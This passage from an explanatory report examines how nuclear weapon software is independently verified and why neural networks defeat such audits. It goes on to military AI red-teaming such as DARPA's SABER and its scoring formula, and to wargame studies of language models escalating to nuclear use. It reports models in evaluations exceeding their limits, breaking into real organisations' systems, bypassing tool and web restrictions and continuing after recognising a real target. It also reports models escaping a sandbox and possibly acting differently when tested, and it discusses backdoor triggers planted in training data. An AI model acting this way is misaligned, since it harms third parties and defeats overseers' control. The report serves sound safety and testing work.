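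Malicious code might also recognise a test and stay dormant. Epifanovskaya describes how the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 checked whether an invented internet address seemed to exist, which would suggest that it was running in a test environment. She worries that malware in a nuclear weapon could look for differences between a test weapon and a real one. NSCCA reduces this danger by ending with tests on hardware equivalent to the real hardware, but it also allows simulations shown to be equivalent.

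One weakness is that the programme office, which has a delivery date to meet, chooses the checkers. The Air Force Safety Center must approve the choice and receives the final report directly from the checkers.

### Reporting a fault without revealing the test

When the checkers find an error in the design, code or documents, they write a discrepancy report. It identifies the requirement the software violates, but may not reveal how the checkers found the error. The Safety Center, or its delegate, decides whether the error affects safety. If it does, the developers must correct it or reduce its effects.

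In the bomber example, the checkers might report that the program can accept an old position after a restart, without saying exactly when they restarted it. Developers who knew the exact moment could write a patch for that case alone. Without it, they have to look for every way an old position could survive. Withholding this detail is meant to guard against dishonest developers, but it may delay honest ones by weeks, because engineers repair a fault faster when they can reproduce it, and some faults appear only under very particular conditions.

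If an error looks like sabotage, the checkers must send the report directly to the Safety Center, since the saboteur could be someone in the programme. But the manual also requires them to give all discrepancy reports to the programme office and states no exception for suspected sabotage, so it is unclear whether the office would see these reports too.

### The dispute over the F-35A

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) provides the best public evidence on how independent the checkers are in practice. It covers the F-15E, B-2 and F-35A, which the Air Force certified in 2022 to carry the new B61-12 nuclear bomb. The Inspector General found that the Air Force had met the certification requirements for all three aircraft, but that its rules on independent verification were unclear.

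In October 2021 the head of weapons safety at the Safety Center wrote a memorandum about a "violation of independence" in the F-35A software check. The Inspector General's published version blacks out most of the specific complaints but states that the checkers relied on the prime contractor's laboratory, staff and software. The programme office explained that the Air Force had no F-35A test laboratory of its own because the contractor owned the equipment and software. The two offices agreed on how to proceed in December 2021, and the Safety Center accepted the check in July 2022.

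The Inspector General and the Safety Center never agreed on whether the checkers had stayed independent. The Inspector General concluded that they had, after interviewing the checkers and the programme office and reading a report in which the checkers attested to their own independence. The Safety Center replied that they had not stayed independent throughout, and the Inspector General answered that it had received no documents showing a breach of the rules. Both positions are possible because the March 2020 edition required "technically, managerially, and financially independent" checkers without defining those words, which made the rule hard to break.

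The finding of compliance is also narrow, because the investigators confirmed that Air Force officials had completed the required tasks and signed the documents but did not evaluate the certification's technical accuracy. They found no evidence that the software was unsafe, but they did not look for any. The more useful lesson for a red team is that a separate company with separate managers can still depend on the developer for everything it needs to run a test.

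The Air Force agreed to define independence, and to explain how checkers may use a contractor's laboratory, in a new edition of its nuclear safety design criteria due by April 2025. That date passed, and in June 2025 the Safety Center gathered more than 80 experts for three days to rewrite the criteria, according to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*. A caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) said the new edition would be published later that year. In early December 2026, the 2022 version still appeared to be the latest public edition. The new one may be late, or the Air Force may have restricted it.

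The delay may affect more than the independence rules. In December 2024 the Pentagon extended its standards to cover unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means", but the new wording takes effect only after the services have revised their own rules. The Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* quotes an official as saying the old standards had not changed substantively since 1960.

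None of these documents explains how to check AI. The 2022 manual and the Department of the Air Force's January 2026 policy directive, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, don't mention it, and Segura's account of the rewrite refers only to "emerging technology". For now, the 2022 manual is the only detailed public text that can be used to test the idea of auditing a neural network.

### A neural network under the same audit

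Suppose the bomber's designers replace the navigation program with a neural network trained on recordings of thousands of flights. The network takes in the sensor and radar readings and reports whether the position is valid. It consists of a short program that multiplies and adds, and a file of perhaps a million numbers, called weights, that were set during training. Those weights affect how the weapon system behaves, so under the manual they count as software.

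Much of NSCCA would still work. The checkers could work for another company, keep their tests secret and report suspected sabotage directly. They could compare the weights file on the aircraft, bit for bit, with the one they had tested. The short program could be written in C, one of the three languages the manual recommends, and always give the same output for the same input.

The ban on self-modifying code would also cause little trouble if the designers froze the weights after training. A network that kept learning in flight would conflict with another rule in the manual, which allows the Air Force to field only the exact configuration it has certified. Its first update in flight would leave the aircraft with an uncertified configuration, even though the designers might argue that learning changed only the network's data and not its instructions.

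The audit fails at the step where the checkers read the source code, which the manual says should be "intelligible and easily audited". In an ordinary navigation program, they might find a line that accepts the position only if the two instruments agree to within 100 metres and the readings are less than a second old. They would also see any extra condition that accepted every position on a certain date. With the network, they can read every line of the short program and all million weights without learning when it will report a valid position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* similarly warns that the opacity of large models can let exploits spread unnoticed.

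The search for unused code would falsely reassure the checkers. The network sends every input through the same multiplications and additions, so the first test would execute nearly every line, and the checkers could report complete coverage after one flight recording. If someone had tampered with the training data so that the network accepted a false position after a rare pattern of readings, the tampering would leave no unused code for the search to find.

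Tracing requirements fails for a similar reason. The manual expects developers to trace each safety requirement to the function that implements it, but nobody can identify the weights that implement "treat the position as invalid after a restart". The designers could sensibly put that rule in ordinary code around the network, but the assurance would then come from that code.

Rebuilding the program from source is also harder. The nearest equivalent would be to retrain the network on the same data. Training usually starts from random numbers, and small rounding differences can build up, so a second run will probably produce different weights unless the engineers have controlled every step. Even a perfect match would show only that the delivered weights came from that data and procedure, not that the network was safe.

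Mathematical proof can recover part of what the audit has lost. For small networks, analysts can sometimes prove that the output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. For example, they might prove that the navigation network never reports a valid position when the two instruments disagree by more than a kilometre. Such proofs are much harder for a network that detects missile launches in satellite images, because nobody can define "a missile launch" as a range of pixel values. Researchers can also work out what some parts of a network respond to, but a partial explanation doesn't rule out every other trigger, as a checker must.

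The rules on human intent offer only limited protection against an error by the network. They require two separate human actions before the software issues the irreversible command to launch or release, and they require that a single action be enough to cancel. Designers could enforce both rules in ordinary code that the network can't change. But the crew's consent to release the bomb doesn't establish that the bomb is over the right place, which the network was supposed to confirm. A false "valid" from the network would remove a safeguard even if the people involved had done everything correctly.

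A commercial language model would break more of the manual's rules. It would normally run on general-purpose computers, which the manual bars from any component that can affect a critical signal. The manual also forbids commercial software unless its source code is available for a full review. For all software that needs an NSATE or NSCCA, it rules out continuous delivery, in which frequent updates are sent out without a separate certification each time. That rule is incompatible with a plan to install the newest model within 30 days.

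Programme offices can apply for exceptions, so the manual's ban on neural networks isn't absolute. But for a network that affects a critical signal, the Safety Center would have to waive the step that most of the audit depends on. That supports Leveson's case for keeping AI out of critical functions, at least for any network whose important properties nobody can prove.

### AI outside the critical path

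The obvious remedy is to keep AI out of the path of the critical signals. The manual already has a design for separating frequently updated software from nuclear critical software, with the two running on separate processors or in protected areas of memory. The nuclear critical software can send status data to the frequently updated software but accepts no data or commands from it. An AI tool on the frequently updated side could read the status of the weapons and advise the crew, but could not send the weapons a command.

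This separation blocks the simplest route from a bad output to a launch, and it leaves a small body of ordinary code that people can read. Officials offer a similar assurance about nuclear command as a whole. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara telling a conference that a human, the President, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

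But a person can pass an AI's mistake on to the weapon system. The manual exempts aircraft mission-planning software from safety certification because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data", but this doesn't ensure that the operator had good information. If an AI planning tool gave the wrong coordinates and an officer typed them in accurately, every critical signal would be genuine and the navigation program would confirm the wrong target as the right one. An NSCCA of the aircraft's software would have found nothing wrong.

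This problem is worse in a warning centre, where the duty officer may have only one AI score. Shanahan warns that AI across nuclear command could create false confidence in the information leaders use to understand events. Requiring two people to act gives little protection if both have relied on the same score.

Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told the same conference that a human had to be in the loop because, if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to tell whether an AI's output was right. The human would need to see more than that output to judge it.

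Neuman also proposed that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for messages from the decision-maker to the forces. The AI could delay or lose messages even if strong encryption kept it from reading or forging them, though such a tool might look harmless under the manual's test for critical signals. The manual treats losing a launch command mostly as a reliability problem and losing a cancellation as a safety problem, so a routing error that might be tolerable for a launch command could be catastrophic for a cancellation.

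The manual does not seem to cover warning centres or planning staffs. The Pentagon defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the people and equipment that support them. A separate, classified directive covers command and control and may contain similar checks.

The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) would instead classify AI by its use. Its "high-consequence" category would include any Pentagon use of AI relating to NC3, intelligence support to lethal targeting, or decision support in time-sensitive operations. That would cover the planning tool and the warning score, even though neither sends a critical signal.

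Even if a tool is classified as dangerous, checkers can't interpret its weights. They could still borrow the parts of NSCCA that work on a neural network, including secret tests, separate employers for checkers and developers, and a comparison of the installed weights with the tested ones. For the planning tool, the rules would also have to cover the step where an officer copies its answer into the weapon system. They could, for example, require a second officer to look up the coordinates in an independent source.

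## Attacking the whole system under operational conditions

A red team can connect a neural network to the equipment it will run with and try to make the whole system fail, even when nobody can interpret the network's weights. Suppose a command uses a model to find missile launchers in drone video. The drone sends its pictures over a radio link, the model marks the launchers, and target-ranking software lists them for an officer. In the laboratory, the model found 95 of 100 launchers in pictures it had never seen. That result covers only the marking step, with pictures the developers chose and nobody interfering.

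### Why laboratory results may not carry over

A model can fail without any enemy action. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that has no training data from freezing weather and becomes inaccurate in the cold. Conditions can also change gradually, as dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape alters. An update to the sensor's software can also change the pictures enough to affect the model's accuracy. Models can't reliably detect when a picture is unlike anything in their training data, so they give an answer anyway. In the launcher example, the model might miss more launchers each week, and the only sign the officer would see is a shorter list.

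An enemy can make things worse at every step by using camouflage and decoys, disrupting the radio link, or breaking into the computers that hold the data and the model. The National Academies consider a break-in the most likely route and warn that ordinary software weaknesses may be a larger risk than the newer attacks aimed at AI.

An enemy might also plant a hidden trigger through the training data, as with the bomber's navigation network, and testers can't try every possible trigger. The National Academies therefore recommend making such tampering hard and running a monitor that checks for declining performance. Testers can plant their own trigger to see whether the monitor detects it. But a monitor that tracks average performance would probably miss a trigger the enemy used only once, to put one wrong building on the list.

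Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Researchers usually give themselves full access to the model and exact control over what it sees, as DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) points out. In this document, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited companies to join a programme on attacking military AI. A printed pattern that fools a model on a screen may fail outdoors, where the light, weather and viewing angle keep changing. DARPA regards the published results as an upper bound on what such attacks can achieve. That seems right for a single method, but an enemy can combine several, for example by stealing the model and using it to design a better decoy. Without a field trial, it is hard to know whether laboratory tests have understated or overstated the danger.

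### Cyber red teams and AI red teams

A field trial of the launcher system needs people who can break into networks and people who can fool models, two groups that rarely work together. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a network, analysing its weaknesses or breaking into ordinary software.

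| | Cyber red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | Networks, accounts and software | The model's inputs and outputs |
| Usual starting point | A particular enemy's goals, resources and methods | A bad behaviour that the testers want to bring out |
| What it tends to miss | A model that gives wrong answers on a secure network | An easier route that avoids the model |
| Usual repair | A small change to the code | Often no complete repair, only safeguards around the model |
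| Working rules | Written rules of engagement and reporting procedures | Often informal |

If a cyber team and an AI team test the launcher system separately, the cyber team might find the network secure and never discover that a decoy fools the model, while the AI team might spend a month on decoys and miss that an intruder with a stolen password could delete launchers from the list.

Sinha and colleagues want to merge AI red-teaming into cyber red-teaming as a specialised branch. They argue that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through AI. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different, and that cybersecurity's procedures could impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing fast.

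The case for merging is stronger for a command system, because the officer needs to know whether the list is right, regardless of how an enemy might corrupt it. The paper doesn't compare a merged team with separate ones to test this. Its counts cover only published work, and military teams may have done more in secret.

A merged team would still have to report some findings differently. Researchers have studied images that fool classifiers for more than a decade and have made little progress against them. If a decoy fools the launcher model, the team therefore has to identify what else in the system would catch the mistake, rather than only recommend fixing the model.

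### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is a two-year attempt to build a combined team. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages the programme, told potential contractors in slides of the same title that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist". The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, more cautiously describes a "limited ability" to assess AI systems already in use. The slides may overstate the gap, since an agency that wants to fund something new has a reason to describe the field as empty, and Bastian's previous unit had helped an Army targeting programme with AI red-teaming. In 2025 there seems to have been no established way to attack a complete AI system in the conditions where forces would use it. The literature that Sinha and colleagues describe fits that narrower claim.

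The programme combines four kinds of method:

- physical methods, which change what the sensors see;
- adversarial AI, which exploits the way a model turns inputs into answers;
- cyber methods, which get into the computers that hold the data or run the model;
- electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors and signals.

In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier thinking had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's teams may attack anywhere from the surroundings and the sensors to the stored data and the computer that runs the finished model. Bastian eventually wants a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends methods.

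Contractors develop the attack methods, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. Other groups, acting as the blue teams, supply vehicles and drones they have already built. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, uses the toolkit to carry out the attacks. According to the DARPA solicitation, this team also designs the exercises and evaluates the results. It therefore assesses its own attacks, a weaker arrangement than the Air Force requires for checking nuclear weapon software.

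Each of the two exercises lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across terrain to a goal while the red team tries to lower its average speed. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions and the red team tries to make more of them fail. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing methods as a baseline.

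The solicitation says the attackers will get no passwords, hidden access or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), issued later that month, says the experiments will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. That comparison would show a commander how much of a system's safety depends on the enemy not knowing how it works.

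DARPA also limits what counts as an attack. The red team may break into the vehicle's computers to corrupt the data its AI uses for steering, but may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the exercise focused on AI, although an enemy would take over the steering if it could. DARPA's answers also exclude language models, cyber attacks on the blue team's command and control nodes, and work on making the blue systems more robust, though the blue teams do get feedback.

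No results from either exercise appear to be public. DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, which would have put the first exercise between March and November 2026 and the second between December 2026 and August 2027. The timetable may have slipped, because DARPA did not announce a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems until February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything the contractors publish, so detailed results may never become public.

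### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with one number:

R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. A vehicle that averages 10 km/h undisturbed and 6 km/h under attack has a P of 0.6.
- T is the time the team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- C is the cost of the attack, on the same kind of scale.
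- θP, θT and θC are weights that add up to 1. They set how much each of the other three terms matters, and DARPA may change them between exercises.

The lower P, T and C are, the higher R is. (For the drone, Bastian's slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. That would make P rise as the attack got more damaging, so the solicitation's definition, given here, is the one that works.)

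Suppose DARPA gives performance a weight of 0.5, and time and cost 0.25 each. In the first experiment the team's attack has a P of 0.6, a T of 0.8 and a C of 0.8. By the last one, the team has brought these down to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6:

- first experiment: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7, so R = 1/0.7, or about 1.43;
- last experiment: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.5, so R = 1/0.5, or 2.0.

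That is a rise of 40 percent, which is DARPA's target for month nine. The targets for months three and six are 10 and 20 percent above the baseline.

The same weights give some odd results for other attacks:

| Attack on the vehicle | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The improved attack above | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| A slow, expensive attack that stops the vehicle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A quick, cheap attack that slows it by 30 percent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
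| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Slowing the vehicle a little scores higher than stopping it, and doing nothing scores the same as stopping it. DARPA presumably wouldn't count doing nothing as an attack, but the formula alone doesn't rule it out. The solicitation describes the measure as a way to explore trade-offs between damage, time and cost, and different weights would change the ranking. An organiser could also require a minimum level of damage before an attack gets a score.

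Changing the weights doesn't help with rare catastrophes, because P measures how often the system fails, not how badly. Suppose a drone completes 90 of 100 missions when it isn't under attack. One attack makes it turn back early on 30 of those 90, which gives a P of 60/90, or 0.67. Another makes it bomb its own side on one of the 90 and doesn't affect the rest, which gives a P of 89/90, or 0.99. If the two attacks take the same time and money, the first gets the higher score.

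So the measure favours cheap attacks that often degrade performance over attacks that rarely succeed but cause disaster. This makes some sense for a supply vehicle, since a real enemy would also look for cheap attacks, and a red team with no budget limit might spend months on exotic ones. It would be a serious mistake for a warning centre, because if P were the share of observation periods that a warning model judged correctly, an attack that caused one false alert in 10,000 periods would hardly change P.

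A better measure for a warning centre would start with the loss to be prevented, as STPA-Sec does. The organisers could name one outcome, such as a false alert that sends bomber crews to their aircraft, and record how much time, money and inside knowledge the team needed to cause it. This would keep the useful part of DARPA's formula without hiding a disaster in an average.

Another problem is that R depends on the attackers' skill as well as the system's weakness. If R rises by 40 percent in nine months against an unchanged vehicle, the team has improved. A commander therefore couldn't use R to compare systems attacked by different teams. Bastian calls 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks require fewer resources and do more damage, so a lower value would mean more danger.

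### From vehicles to command software

The planned exercises concern a ground vehicle and a drone, so any lesson for command software is an inference, but some of the approach should carry over. A warning centre also depends on sensors, data links, stored training data and model updates, and a red team could attack each in turn. The team could also combine attack methods and vary how much it knew about the system in advance.

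Damage would be harder to measure in a warning centre than in a vehicle. Testers can drive a vehicle over the same ground many times in a week and see it slow down. A warning centre can't practise on real missile attacks, and its output goes to officers who compare it with other evidence and may reject it. DARPA intends to count effects on the decisions of a person supervising the vehicle or drone, but supervising one machine is very different from making decisions in a conference of commanders. The ban on attacking command and control nodes also excludes the part of the system that would matter most here.

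The closest public work on command software comes from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, where Bastian worked before DARPA. According to AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, which seems to date from 2024, the institute was advising on the Army's next command and control system and helping to develop a way to red-team it. Bastian said that suitable exercises and playbooks for such an AI-enabled system "don't really exist". The Threat Systems Management Office, which normally does this red-teaming for the Army, had never tried it against AI. Bastian thought developing what was needed could take another couple of years.

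One of the institute's tools, PROTECT, runs simulated attacks against a model and reports its weaknesses. Another, CyberVAN, imitates networks of different sizes, from a small unit's to a large organisation's, so a team can attack a copy. Bastian was especially worried about versions of the command software on small devices near the front, where an enemy has more chances to tamper with them. AFCEA reports plans and tools but no findings about the command system itself.

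SABER's methods are supposed to pass to the Threat Systems Management Office, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's operational test office, among others. After the 2025 staff cuts, the test office may have few people free to learn the methods when the programme ends.

### Keeping tests away from live systems

The more realistic a test attack is, the more harm it can do if it reaches real equipment. In 1979, simulated data reached live warning screens. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, add another danger because they can act on the outside world during a test.

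Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several unintended actions by its Claude models during tests and internal use. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data and on its own web-access tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

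Earlier cases were more serious, and in those the company believed the test was sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computers and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had left it connected to the internet, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic discovered this in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, although the earliest case dated from April. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the break-ins.

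Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed because it left out some records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but concluded that it wasn't, partly because it took the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged them. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. These were separate incidents, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

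For a military test, the false instruction is the most worrying part. An agent told it is in an exercise might treat a real unit on the network as part of the simulation and send it a real order. The isolation therefore has to work even if the agent is wrong about what is real.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to take several precautions for cyber evaluations:

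- The environment has no internet connection by default, and staff check this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Staff confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way.
- The instructions state what the model must not do. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
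- A monitor watches the model during the run, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside its limits.

A red team attacking a copy of the launcher system could use all of these precautions. It would also have to disconnect the copy from the live target list and from every network that carries orders. Software barriers may not isolate the copy well enough. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached another company's live systems. For software that can alert forces or pass on orders, physically separate computers, like those in NORAD's test centre after 1979, are safer.

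Isolation makes a test less realistic. An isolated copy of the launcher system receives no live video, and maintainers may change a setting on the live system but not on the copy. The team can reduce the lack of live video by replaying recordings or using a link that lets data in but nothing out. Someone also has to compare the copy with the live system before each test and after every update, or the team may spend weeks attacking an outdated version.

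## Testing language models and human operators in simulated crises

Testers can't check a language model's advice on a blockade or a nuclear threat the way they can check a model that marks launchers in drone video against the footage, because experts disagree about the right response and nobody can try out the alternatives. Researchers therefore put the model through a simulated crisis many times and count how often it chooses a disastrous action. A bad recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it, so a complete test also covers the officer who receives it.

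### An air war between six countries

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether language models pick unlawful targets. Each run starts with the same crisis in the air between six anonymous countries, all played by a single model. On each of 14 turns, every country chooses three actions from a menu of 30 and writes down its reasons. All six countries receive a summary of everyone's actions before the next turn. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently, Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times per model, ten in each of three regions.

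Half the actions on the menu are strikes. Five hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five hit civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a city. Two of Drinkall's measures count the civilian and dual-use strikes in each run. Two others estimate the harm, one as the average over all the strikes a model chose and the other as the worst strike in each run. Both use a casualty figure for each kind of target, which Drinkall averaged from three real attacks. The figures range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

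| Model | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Runs with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | Two thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | One sixth | 14.77 |

A run contains up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets less than 2 percent of the time. The intervals are wide, and the only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini 2.5.

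In runs with any civilian strikes, all three models averaged roughly five. The models seem to differ mainly in how often they start attacking civilians, not in how many strikes they make once they start, although for Gemini 2.5 this rests on only five runs. The estimated casualties per strike also rose during the simulation, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which a test that asked each model a single question would not have detected.

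Newer models have replaced all three, so these numbers don't describe the models a command would install today. Without a human baseline, nobody knows how often officers given the same options would have bombed the airport.

### Nuclear crises

The 2024 studies that started this line of work used even older models. Rivera and colleagues, whose simulation Drinkall adapted, found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China wargame.

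Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced one action and secretly chose its actual action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced the chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident or an unauthorised act, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

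The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is slightly misleading. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the model had chosen a lesser nuclear action, and the software's accident rule raised it to the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash once chose all-out war deliberately.

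GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only open-ended scenarios would have called it cautious. Payne admits that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose other details may explain part of the difference. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

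Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of an interactive game so that they could test at a larger scale. They questioned eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. All of them recommended actual use in less than 2 percent of answers.

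The answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for a command. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers who asked it the same question could get very different advice. Consistency does not prove safety, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

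Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but in fewer than 2 percent of answers here, partly because each game gave them repeated chances to do so. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games. The observed figures are more than twice that, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as an opponent who retaliates, a deadline or the way the game is set up.

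### The model or the game

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of how a wargame is set up. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed AI players with a border dispute. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run just a few times, so the result is only suggestive. Unlike in Payne's game, players could write their own moves and at first had no set goal. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only those two features.

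A different explanation is that models learned to escalate from their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about backing down. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

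Small changes in the prompt can matter as much as the scenario. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and Touchent wrote in the prompt that the leadership expected to win. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs. That rate rose to 93 percent when it was told to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 percent when it was told to do so in Japanese. Several other models launched in nearly every run, whatever the language.

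Given results like these, it makes little sense to describe a model as simply hawkish or cautious. Staff officers will also write prompts with deadlines and demands for victory, and their wording will vary. If an extra sentence about the format of the analysis can more than double the rate of nuclear launches, that is still a fault in a decision-support tool. A red team should look for it by varying the prompts. It should also test the tool as installed, with its standing instructions and documents, because these could change the answers too.

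Another objection is that the models know it is only a game. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe moves in a board game with no mention of deaths. People may be affected in a similar way. A policy brief by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, mentions research in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. A red team shouldn't use such rates to predict a real crisis, but military staffs hold exercises and play wargames, and a planner could easily get around a refusal, even unintentionally, by calling the question an exercise.

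Having people play the same game can help show which behavior is specific to the models. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that student teams had used in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both groups chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, so escalation was not unique to the models. But students are a weak standard for a command staff, and a model that matches them may still choose wrongly.

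There is no record of a nuclear war between two states to check these results against, and running a model thousands of times doesn't make up for that. League and Dawson compare it to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They suggest comparing models with human players, historical crises and mathematically optimal play. Historical comparisons can also mislead, since in their Napoleonic games France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game.

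Simulated crises are most useful for finding errors that a red team can recognize despite the lack of data. A red team can't tell whether a limited nuclear threat would have ended a particular crisis, but it can tell that a hospital is not a lawful target in these scenarios, or that a tool shouldn't recommend both restraint and a nuclear threat on identical facts.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

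Officials usually respond to such results by saying that a human makes the final decision. That is an assumption about how people behave, and experimenters can test it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice affected the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include people who were right to change their answer. If the pattern holds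 for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more trusting than no training would.

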